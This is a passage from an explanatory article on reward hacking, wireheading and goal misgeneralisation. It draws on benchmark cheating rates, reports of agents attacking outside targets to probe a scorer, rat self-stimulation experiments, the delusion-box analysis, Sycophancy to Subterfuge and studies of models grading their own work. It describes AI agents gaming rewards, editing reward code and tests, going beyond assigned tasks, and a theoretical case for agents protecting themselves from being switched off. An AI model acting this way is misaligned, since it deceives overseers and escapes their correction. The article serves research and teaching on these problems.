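More capable models generally cheated more often in this benchmark, so ability seems to matter as well. Its effect is hard to separate from that of training, because more capable models have usually also had more practice at passing automatic tests. Training on tasks that reward shortcuts may even lead to misbehaviour elsewhere. The benchmark's tests were deliberately altered to reward the wrong program, so the 76 per cent is GPT-5's cheating rate when honest work can't succeed. It is weak evidence of how often GPT-5 cheats when honest work can succeed.

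Cheating also makes ability harder to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In June 2026, METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied with how it scored cheating, and it did not regard them as robust. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, with 40 honest successes, 20 cheats and 40 failures. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheats count as failures and 60 per cent if they count as successes, so the scoring determines whether it reaches the 50 per cent threshold. Neither rate shows whether the model would have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had been closed.

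Two reports from later in 2026 describe agents that went beyond their assigned tasks. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a July security evaluation had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. In September, The Next Web reported on tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In those tests, an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards off, attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

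In the Hugging Face case, the agents clearly needed access, because they were supposed to be isolated and could not have reached the company if they had been. METR's account of their aim suggests that the proxy also played a part, since agents that can raise their score by studying the scorer have a reason to look for it. The difference between Astra and Sol is what one would expect if more capable models do this more. But the two models also differ in their training, and an attack outside the assignment is reward hacking only if it served to raise a score.

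## Wireheading

An agent that controls its own reward signal can collect reward without bringing about what the signal was meant to track. Psychologists gave rats this kind of control in an experiment published in 1954. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that James Olds had noticed one rat kept returning to the place in an open field where it had received an electrical pulse to the brain. Olds and Milner then let rats deliver the pulse themselves by pressing a large lever (*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, 1954).

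NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes an experiment in which rats could press a lever to send current through electrodes in their brains. The lever worked for three hours and then stopped working for half an hour. The experimenters divided the time into 30-second periods and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed in 75 to 92 per cent of the periods while the lever worked, and in 6 to 21 per cent after it stopped. At many other sites the current made no difference, and at a few the rats avoided it.

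Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, gave hourly rates for a range of sites.

| Site of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Any site, no current (after the first hour) | 5 or fewer |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area | about 3,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |

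One rat pressed a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the next lever, enduring shocks far more painful than hungry rats would bear for food, even after a day without eating.

But not every site had this effect. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed about 1,000 times whether it had the lever for one hour a day or for 24, so it apparently had enough. At some sites hunger or hormones still affected how hard a rat worked, so the current had not simply replaced the animals' ordinary needs. One animal pressed three times as often when hungry, though only at one strength of current. A castrated rat with an electrode in another region ignored even strong currents until it received testosterone.

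Neuroscientists later came to think that cells releasing the chemical dopamine played a crucial part in the rats' self-stimulation. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) used light to activate only such cells in mice. The mice learned to press for the light, and unlike mice working for food, they didn't slow down as they got more.

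Most researchers long assumed that dopamine produced pleasure. Kent Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes how experiments on food reward in rats forced his group to abandon this view and separate "wanting" from "liking". Rats with almost no dopamine won't seek food, but they still lick their lips at a sweet taste. A rat pressing the lever may therefore badly want the next pulse without enjoying it much. This counts against picturing wireheading as bliss and weakens the case of Tyre's imagined speaker, who valued only pleasant sensation and wanted a device to supply it.

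### When the box contains something else

Olds's rats had nothing else worth doing in the box. To find out how much that mattered, an experimenter has to offer an alternative.

In the best-known result of this kind, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy reported in 1965 that some rats with one hour a day to choose between food and stimulation spent it on stimulation and starved. Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, point out that these early studies used an unusual feeding schedule, and that later ones got similar results with other sources of stress in place of the current. They stimulated twelve rats continuously for three to six weeks, with food always available. The rats ate about a quarter less for up to 20 days and lost 4 to 6 per cent of their weight, then regained it while the current was still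 on. These rats couldn't turn the current on or off, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have chosen, but it does make it unlikely that stimulation alone destroys the appetite.

In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) kept five rats at about 90 per cent of their normal weight and let each choose, 100 times a session, between a half-second burst of stimulation and one or two sugar pellets. The stimulation came in five strengths, from one the rat would barely press for to one that made it press nearly as fast as it could. The rats clearly preferred the sugar at some strengths and had no clear preference at the others. Five rats are too few to rule out a weak preference for the stimulation, and each choice gave only one burst, whereas a rat in Olds's box could have thousands an hour.

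The appeal of the stimulation also depends on what accompanies it. *Nesfatin-1 decreases the motivational and rewarding value of food* describes eight well-fed mice that chose between sugar water and a second bottle. When the second bottle held plain water, the mice took 84.6 per cent of their drink from the sugar water. Stimulating their dopamine cells with a pulse of light after every third lick of plain water cut that to 53.3 per cent, which put the stimulation about level with sugar. When the second bottle held sucralose, a sweetener without calories, the light cut the preference for sugar from 81.7 per cent to 19.9 per cent.

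Drugs are a looser analogy to wireheading, but there are many more choice experiments with them. Magalie Lenoir and colleagues found in 2007 that 94 per cent of their rats preferred water sweetened with saccharin to intravenous cocaine. *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* (Nowak, Estes and colleagues, 2025) cites several reports that rats give up stimulants, alcohol and opioids for tasty food or the company of another rat. It also cites reports that they go back to the drug if its dose is high enough or the alternative is hard enough to get.

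In their own experiment, reported in a preprint, a dose of cocaine always took three lever presses, while a sugar pellet took one press on the first trial of a session and 50 on the last. Rats mostly chose sugar when it took few presses and cocaine when sugar took many. The experimenters then tried three changes: a day without food, a cocaine lever that delivered nothing, and a burst of unpleasant noise with each dose. Each change led the male rats, but not the females, to choose sugar more often.

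In the late 1970s, the Rat Park experiments tested whether rats' surroundings affect how much morphine they drink. Bruce Alexander and colleagues housed some rats together in a large enclosure and others alone in small cages, and the isolated rats drank more. According to Suzanne Gage and Harry Sumnall's review in *Addiction Classics*, a follow-up with rats that had never had morphine found this difference only when the solution was very sweet and contained little of the drug.

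Petrie (1996), in *Environment Is Not the Most Important Variable in Determining Oral Morphine Consumption*, tried twice to repeat the result and failed. The isolated rats drank less morphine than those in the original experiment, and Petrie suspected that a change in the breeding colony had altered the animals. Khoo (2020), in *Have we reproduced Rat Park?*, concluded that nobody had directly replicated the original, whose methods fall short of current standards. But Khoo found that richer housing reliably reduces opioid use in other experiments. Khoo also found that it can reduce the use of other drugs, though some experiments showed no effect and the results varied with age, sex, genes and drug.

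How often an animal presses a lever for brain stimulation in an empty box is a poor guide to what it would do in a fuller one, where sugar and the company of other animals can compete with stimulation because they give the brain rewards of comparable size. The same may not be true of an artificial agent. If its reward has a fixed maximum and it can set the signal to that maximum, nothing else in its environment can give it more reward.

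### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out what ideal agents would do in that position. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by a prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected value.

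A delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the world produces an observation, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives the result. At first d changes nothing. But each of the agent's actions has two parts, one that acts on the world and one that rewrites d, so the agent can make itself observe anything it likes. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the box a precise analogy to the rat's lever for an agent that learns from reward, and a natural way to extend the idea to agents that have no reward signal.

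Ring and Orseau compared four agents.

| Agent | What it values | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high number in the reward part of its observation | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal, which counts once | Fakes those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Makes its observations predictable |
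| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out environments it had thought possible | Doesn't use it consistently |

The reward-seeker has to be fairly sure that the box exists before it uses it. Let P be the probability it assigns to there being a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves it alone. Using the box has an expected reward of more than P per step. Leaving it alone has an expected reward of less than Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if honest work would earn the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is 0.67 if r̄ is 0.5 and 0.91 if r̄ is 0.9. A higher r̄ delays the switch, but only until the agent has explored enough to be sure that the box exists.

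The goal-seeker is more willing to use the box, because it halves the value of success for each step of delay. If reaching the real goal takes ten steps and getting the fake observations takes three, it uses the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or about 0.8 per cent.

The prediction-seeker replaces its observations of a complicated world with a simple sequence it writes itself. Both it and the goal-seeker blind themselves to the world, but the reward-seeker doesn't, because it can alter the reward and let all other information through.

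The knowledge-seeker's interest is the opposite of the prediction-seeker's, because it learns most from observations it didn't expect. A sequence it programmed into the box itself gives it no information about which of the many possible worlds lies behind the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that this may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. Such an agent would keep looking at the real world, but its utility function includes nothing about people, and it might find many harmful experiments informative.

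Most of these results are informal arguments, as Ring and Orseau acknowledge by labelling them "statements". They also concern agents that maximise a stated quantity perfectly, which no existing system does.

### Would a wireheading agent be harmless?

An agent with its reward fixed at the maximum may not stay inactive and harmless if events can destroy it. Ring and Orseau's agents could at first stay inactive, because nothing could happen to them. Ring and Orseau then made them mortal by storing the agent's program inside the world, where events could overwrite it.

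They defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its program is still the original one and 0 if it isn't. Then they considered a simple case in which the reward-seeker's program can only stay as it is or turn into a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to output zero. The reward-seeker can keep its reward at 1 while its program is intact, but its reward is 0 for as long as it is a simpleton. This gives it the same utility function as the survival agent. Two ideal agents with the same utility function and horizon behave the same way, so in this case the reward-seeker behaves like the survival agent.

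The knowledge-seeker has to stay intact to go on learning, but it doesn't reduce to a survival agent, because it also needs something new to observe.

The reward-seeker gains nothing from further tampering, since its reward is already at the maximum, but it has a great deal to gain from dealing with whoever might switch it off. Suppose, for illustration, that the maximum reward is 1 per step, that the agent looks 1,000 steps ahead, and that each step brings a 1 per cent chance of being switched off for good. It can expect a total reward of about 100. Cutting the risk to 0.1 per cent would raise that to about 632. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways for the goal-seeking agent to find a safe state in which to use the box. The same options would serve a reward-seeker.

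This argument applies only to an agent that cares about future reward, understands what threatens that reward and can do something about the threat. An agent that valued only its next reward would have no reason to protect later ones. The cleaning robot with the bent wire may also be harmless if it has learned to bend the wire but does no planning. Ring and Orseau found that a survival agent may stop exploring in some environments because it believes that one of its actions would get its program deleted. Such an agent might be timid rather than aggressive. But a capable planner with a long horizon would not be content with its current reward and would try to protect its future reward. Even Olds's rats, which had no idea who controlled the current, would cross a painful grid for three more pulses.

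### Judging the future by present values

Several formal remedies change how an agent evaluates tampering. Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed one in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). The cleaning robot earns 10 points a day by cleaning. If it could rewrite its own reward function, it could earn 100 a day for doing nothing. Its plans cover five days, and the table shows three ways it could add up the points.

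| How the robot scores the five days | Leaves the function alone | Rewrites it |
|---|---|---|
| By whatever function it has on each day | 50 | 500 |
| By its present function, assuming it would go on cleaning | 50 | 50 |
| By its present function, expecting that it would stop cleaning | 50 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent that are able to rewrite their own utility function. A hedonistic agent rewrites it, while an ignorant agent sees no difference between rewriting it and leaving it alone, and so may rewrite it by accident. A realistic agent leaves it alone, and they prove that an ideal realistic agent has no incentive to make a change that would lead it to act worse by its current utility function.

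Hibbard gives much the same reason for his own lack of interest in methamphetamine. He expects the drug would change his motives so that he no longer cared about his health or his wife, and he cares about them now.

The proof assumes an agent that foresees the effects of changing itself. The remedy preserves whatever function the agent has, including any mistakes, so a realistic agent has the same reason to resist an owner who tries to correct a mistake as it has to leave its function alone. The remedy also doesn't protect the sensor. If the present function scores sensor readings, the agent can still score highly by bending a wire, just as Armstrong's company-running AI did by seizing the ticker.

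Hibbard proposes to solve that problem by defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. If a robot knows it has bent the wire, the floor is still dirty in its model, so it gains nothing from bending the wire. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard thinks an agent without one would soon fail in simpler ways, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. The designers would also have to find the part of a learned model that represents dirt, which may again be hard to tell from the part that represents doorways.

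### Putting a constraint back

Everitt and Marcus Hutter took another approach in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their agent treats reward as evidence about what its designers want, and tries to do what they want. This alone doesn't prevent wireheading, because an agent can manufacture evidence.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its owner wants a clean floor and a 10 per cent chance that the owner wants it to keep still. Success is worth 1 in either case, so cleaning has an expected value of 0.9. But the robot could keep still and bend the wire so that the reward reads 1. If it treats that reading as genuine evidence of what the owner wants, it will conclude that the owner wanted it to keep still and that it has achieved a value of 1, so it will rate tampering above cleaning.

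Everitt and Hutter prevent this by comparing two predictions. The robot's beliefs about its owner imply a 10 per cent chance of a reward of 1 for keeping still, while its knowledge of the wiring implies that the reward will certainly be 1. The robot may take only actions for which the two predictions agree, so it may not tamper with the wire. If it left the wire alone, keeping still would have an expected value of only 0.1, so it would clean instead.

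A weaker robot that couldn't reach the wire wouldn't need the rule. The design gives a capable robot an internal constraint to replace the one that inability used to provide. It works only if the robot starts with sensible beliefs about the owner and understands the wiring well enough to detect the mismatch. If the robot doesn't know that bending the wire affects the reading, the rule won't stop it. The rule could also forbid honest work such as cleaning, because the two predictions would disagree about that too if the sensor were broken and always read zero.

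*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, later put several remedies into one framework. It uses diagrams in which an arrow from one quantity to another means the first influences the second. An agent can have an incentive to tamper with its reward function if a chain of arrows runs from its action to the reward function and on to the reward it tries to maximise. Designers can remove the incentive by breaking the chain, for example by having the agent evaluate all imagined futures with its current reward function, so that later versions don't affect the score.

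This remedy comes in two forms. In the first, the agent considers how a change to the function would affect its later behaviour, so it has a reason to protect the function, even from its designers. In the second, it plans as if its later behaviour would stay the same, so it has no reason to alter or protect the function. Designers who expect to make corrections may prefer the second form, but such an agent won't take care to avoid accidental damage to its function. Tampering with the inputs is a separate problem, which designers can prevent by basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, much as Hibbard suggests.

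The diagram has to include every arrow. If the designers forget one, such as the arrow from the robot's brush to the sensor wire, they may leave that route open. The diagram also has to describe what the agent is actually maximising, which is much disputed for trained agents.

### Whether trained agents seek reward at all

Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward in common training methods strengthens the computations that led to it, and that people had misread this role. If the cleaning robot never bent the wire during training, no reward ever strengthened wire-bending or any thought that leads to it. The robot might later understand exactly how the wire works and still have no particular interest in bending it. Turner accepts that AIXI maximises reward, because it is defined to do so, but his claim is about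 trained agents. As with the baby and the juice pouch, what the robot could reach early on may have a lasting effect on its goals.

The argument undermines the assumption that trained agents must want reward, but it doesn't show that they won't. A robot that happens to bend the wire while it is still learning will receive high reward, and training will then strengthen wire-bending as it would any other rewarded behavior. An agent trained on thousands of unrelated tasks might also come to aim at the score, since the score is the only thing the tasks have in common.

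In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model would tamper with its reward without having directly practised doing so. They trained the model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery. Then they gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials. The rate was tiny, and the experimenters had designed the training to encourage gaming, but the result is evidence against a strict reading of Turner's argument, on which an agent does only what earned reward before.

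In his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might behave, explains why an agent might or might not want to seize its own reward signal. The agent he describes plans by imagining possible futures, and a value function learned from past rewards rates each one. It can imagine seizing the signal before it has ever done so, and the rating depends on what it learned to credit for earlier rewards. If it credited only clean floors, a future where it has seized the signal and the floor is dirty rates badly, but if it gave some of the credit to the reward signal itself, that future has some appeal.

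Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead from a strong one. Most people would like to feel better, all else being equal, but few would give up everything else for it. He also notes that wireheading once may retrain the value function and make the agent want more. An agent that foresees this may refuse to try it, just as many people refuse to try heroin. This is a less ideal form of the realistic agent's reasoning. Byrnes also rejects the idea that a wireheading AI would be harmless, for reasons similar to Ring and Orseau's.

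Brian Tomasik, who writes about the suffering that future technology might cause, has argued that the agents that survive will mostly be ones that don't wirehead. Agents that wirehead stop doing useful work, so developers discard them and competitors overtake them. This argument is plausible for obvious cases, such as a robot vacuum that sits in the corner with its suction off. It is weaker for an agent that keeps doing enough work to satisfy its owner while protecting its access to the reward signal, because selection acts on what developers and competitors can detect. Selection also requires continued competition, so it would no longer affect an agent that had secured itself against every rival.

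### Language models that grade their own work

Developers increasingly let language models assess their own output, and some use the assessments in training. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests what happens when a model's own grade becomes its reward.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a tampering action is always available and always earns 1, and that honest actions earn at most some r below 1 on average. Tampering at every step earns the largest possible total. Acting honestly for one step and then doing as well as possible earns at least 1 − r less on average, so tampering is the better choice in every situation, whatever the discount factor. This proof applies to an ideal agent that maximises the reward it receives. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces anything similar.

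Their experiment used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, solve single-digit arithmetic problems, and summarise news articles in one sentence. A formula that measures word overlap with a reference summary scored the last task. Each training run had 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

- In the control condition, the model gave an answer and received its true score as reward.
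- In the "honest" condition, it also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the true score.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, it graded its answer and received the grade as its reward.

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so they differed only in whether the grade controlled the reward. When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20.

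In the selfgrade condition, the models' grades for their summaries exceeded the true scores by about 0.92 on average, compared with 0.55 in the honest condition. The models therefore badly overrated their summaries even when their grades earned them nothing. For film reviews, the selfgrade gap was only about 0.20, and in the honest condition the gaps for reviews and arithmetic were close to zero or negative. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their grades most where quality is hard to judge.

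Part of the larger gap for summaries probably comes from worse summaries. If the honest models' true score was about 0.20, like the control models', their average grade was about 0.75 and the selfgrade models' was about 0.97. Higher grades would then account for 0.22 of the difference between the two gaps, and worse summaries for the other 0.15.

Nothing in the selfgrade condition directly rewarded a good summary. The training method also compares each reward with a running average of recent ones, so once nearly every grade was close to 1, the model had little left to learn from. Africa and Ting observe that Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, and suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But a correct answer brought no reward by itself in that condition, so Mistral may just have been getting right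 the arithmetic it could already do.

The result also fits Turner's account, because the models awarded high grades during training and reward strengthened that behavior. No model had to understand its reward channel or have the goal of controlling it. Basing the reward on the true score removed the extra inflation in these models. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for models that understand their situation better, which could inflate their grades to win people's trust or to influence whether a company deploys them.

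## Learned goals when training conditions change

Even an accurate reward signal that the agent can't tamper with doesn't determine which goal the agent learns. The cleaning robot, for example, learned to go to doorways instead of looking for dirt.

### Goals that training can't tell apart

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines this problem exactly. Let U be the objective the designers train on and V some other goal. There is goal–environment ambiguity between U and V if they have exactly the same best policies under every condition that occurs in training.

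Their definition of goal misgeneralisation has two parts. The agent achieves one goal, U, as well as possible under the training conditions. Under some new conditions, it achieves a different goal, V, as well as possible but does very badly at U.

Suppose the building where the cleaning robot trained has ten doorways with a gram of dirt in each. Visiting all ten is best whether the goal is to collect dirt or to visit doorways, so the building is ambiguous between these goals. In a building where all the dirt is under the desks, a robot that visits every doorway fully achieves the doorway goal but collects no dirt.

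Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method might produce any of the agents that do as well as possible by U in training, it might produce an agent of this kind. This follows because an agent that pursues V also does as well as possible by U in training. The proof does not establish how likely this is. Actual training methods favour some goals over others, and only experiments can show which.

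The main concern is honesty. Suppose a company trains a model to judge whether computer programs are correct, and an engineer marks its answers. The model might learn to report whether a program is correct, or to predict what the engineer will conclude. Both goals lead to the same answers on simple programs, but to different answers on programs whose faults the engineer would miss. So even if every mark in training is right, the marks alone can't guarantee an honest model. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, a model earns the most reward by repeating them.

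### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation, which uses a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one route.

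In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random place the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. It could still get through levels, but it had learned to move right rather than to get the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. This small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

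More varied training largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often in the test. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

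Varying the training environment doesn't always correct a learned goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, at first with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always worked. Training was no longer strictly ambiguous between finding the cheese and going to the corner, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A goal can therefore survive training even if it earns slightly less reward than the intended one.

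In another of their mazes, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening them. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. When the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Like the birds that sought novelty to find worms, the agent had learned to pursue a means to its reward, and it continued when that means was no longer scarce.

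The learned goal can also be unclear. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall where the coin used to be, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Their training method also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so the two networks had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

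### Treating a reward as evidence

The CoinRun agent learned a different goal even though its reward function was correct. Designers also write rewards that are correct only in the environments they had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat such a reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly treats an agent's behaviour as evidence of what that agent wants.

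In one example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the robot to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she scores each. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered, so any score the reward gives lava is meaningless.

Their method assumes that Alice usually writes rewards that work well in the training environment. If w is the reward she really has in mind, w̃ the one she writes and M the training environment, then

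P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × the average reward under w that a robot following w̃ earns in M)

A larger β means more confidence in Alice's skill. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w, given what she wrote. M contains no lava, so a true reward that severely punishes lava explains her choice as well as one that ignores it. So the robot should conclude that it doesn't know how Alice feels about lava.

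Suppose the target is worth 10 points and each step costs 1. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses lava, and a detour takes 8. If the robot reads Alice's reward literally and lava is worth 0 points, it expects 6 points from the direct route and 2 from the detour, so it walks into the lava. If it instead thinks lava might be worth 20, 0 or −20 points, with equal probability, the average is still zero, so a robot that maximises its expected reward also walks into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot compare the worst case for each route, which is −14 for the direct route and 2 for the detour, so it takes the detour.

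The experiments used small grid worlds. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps added 5 per cent lava. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square, none of which identified lava. The method still helped, though less when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrain.

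A robot this cautious also avoids good things that its designer forgot to mention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot could ask the designer about anything it is unsure of. The method also requires information about which environments the designer had in mind, and an explicit list of possible rewards to plan from. The CoinRun agent has a network that tends to move right and no such list, so this method would not correct it.

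### Agents trained on one goal and then another

The CoinRun experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but designers can't use them to predict which goal it will learn. Developers also usually train modern systems in stages, each with its own objective. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history.

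Their agents moved through mazes of eight by eight squares, and a program generated a new maze for each attempt. Each maze contained a goal object in one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring), which made 12 possible objects. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on one of the eight red or black objects. This produced 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 for the main analysis. They trained another 190 agents in mazes with a second object that gave no reward, and used all 298 agents to test their predictions.

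For the test, the researchers placed two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent made 100 attempts at each pair. Training hadn't rewarded any particular choice between two such objects, so the agents might have chosen erratically.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other, so one score per object is enough to describe a consistent agent's preferences. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining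 pairs, averaged over all the agents.

The scores showed several patterns:

- Shape usually counted for more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.
- Preferences from the first stage lasted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, though neither had earned it anything in the second stage.
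- A shared feature grew stronger and held back new ones. When an agent that had trained on one red object trained next on a red cross, it came to value red more, and it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.
- Order mattered when the goals shared a feature. The agent often valued crosses much less if the cross came second.

The rule about shape has exceptions. An agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues had also found that a maze agent trained on a yellow diagonal line favoured colour over shape. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Which feature an agent prefers seems to depend on the shapes and colours involved, and perhaps on the network.

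### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. It works as follows:

1. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw. Here w holds the ten numbers, φ marks which colour and shape the object has, and S is a table that makes some features count for more and lets training on one feature affect another.
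2. The values determine the predicted choices. The chance of choosing an object is proportional to eᵛ, and reaching neither object has a value of zero.
3. The method simulates the first training stage by adjusting w in small steps to make choosing the goal more likely. A setting called τ limits this, so that with only the goal in the maze the adjustments stop when its value reaches 1/τ.
4. The simulation of the second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced.
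5. The method compares the predicted choices with those of the real agents and adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error. Together these contain 57 numbers, which are the same for all the agents.

If training runs until the adjustments stop, each stage changes w to

w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The first part of the bracket is the gap between the goal's current value and the value it needs. The rest of the formula divides this gap among the features. Suppose every feature counts equally, all values start at zero, and the goal needs a value of 2.

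| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

After training on the red cross, a red diamond is already worth 1 because it is red. The second stage adds only 1 more point, divided between red and diamond. Red therefore grows stronger, and diamond ends up with half the value it would have had alone. The value of crosses stays at 1 because nothing in the second stage lowers it. This calculation reproduces three of the patterns that Brown and Young found: lasting preferences, stronger shared features and weaker new ones.

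The fitted table S adds the differences between features. Starting from zero, the cross accounts for about two thirds of the value of a red cross. Red accounts for about 56 per cent of the value of a red diamond, which fits the agent that preferred red things to diamonds.

Across all the agents, the method picked the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of pairs, again excluding near-ties. This fell to 79.03 per cent when Brown and Young ignored attempts in which the agent reached neither object, probably because the count then included more pairs that the agents mostly ignored. They had fitted the method to these same agents, but its error was only slightly higher on agents they had held back. When fitted only to one-stage agents, it also predicted two-stage agents much better than guessing.

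A simpler version of the method that used only the last stage of training got 77.28 per cent of its predictions right. A version that used both stages but ignored their order got 87.10 per cent right, nearly as good as the full method. The first stage therefore has a lasting effect. The order of the stages changed some agents a lot, but accounting for it improved the predictions only a little overall.

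These results come from one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, in at most two stages. They also assume that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which works for red crosses but may not work for a goal such as honesty. The study shows that training history can affect preferences predictably, but not that the same formula works for a language model.

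### When a narrow habit spreads

Language models are trained in more stages than these agents. A developer first trains a model on a large amount of text, then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then behaved badly in ways unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

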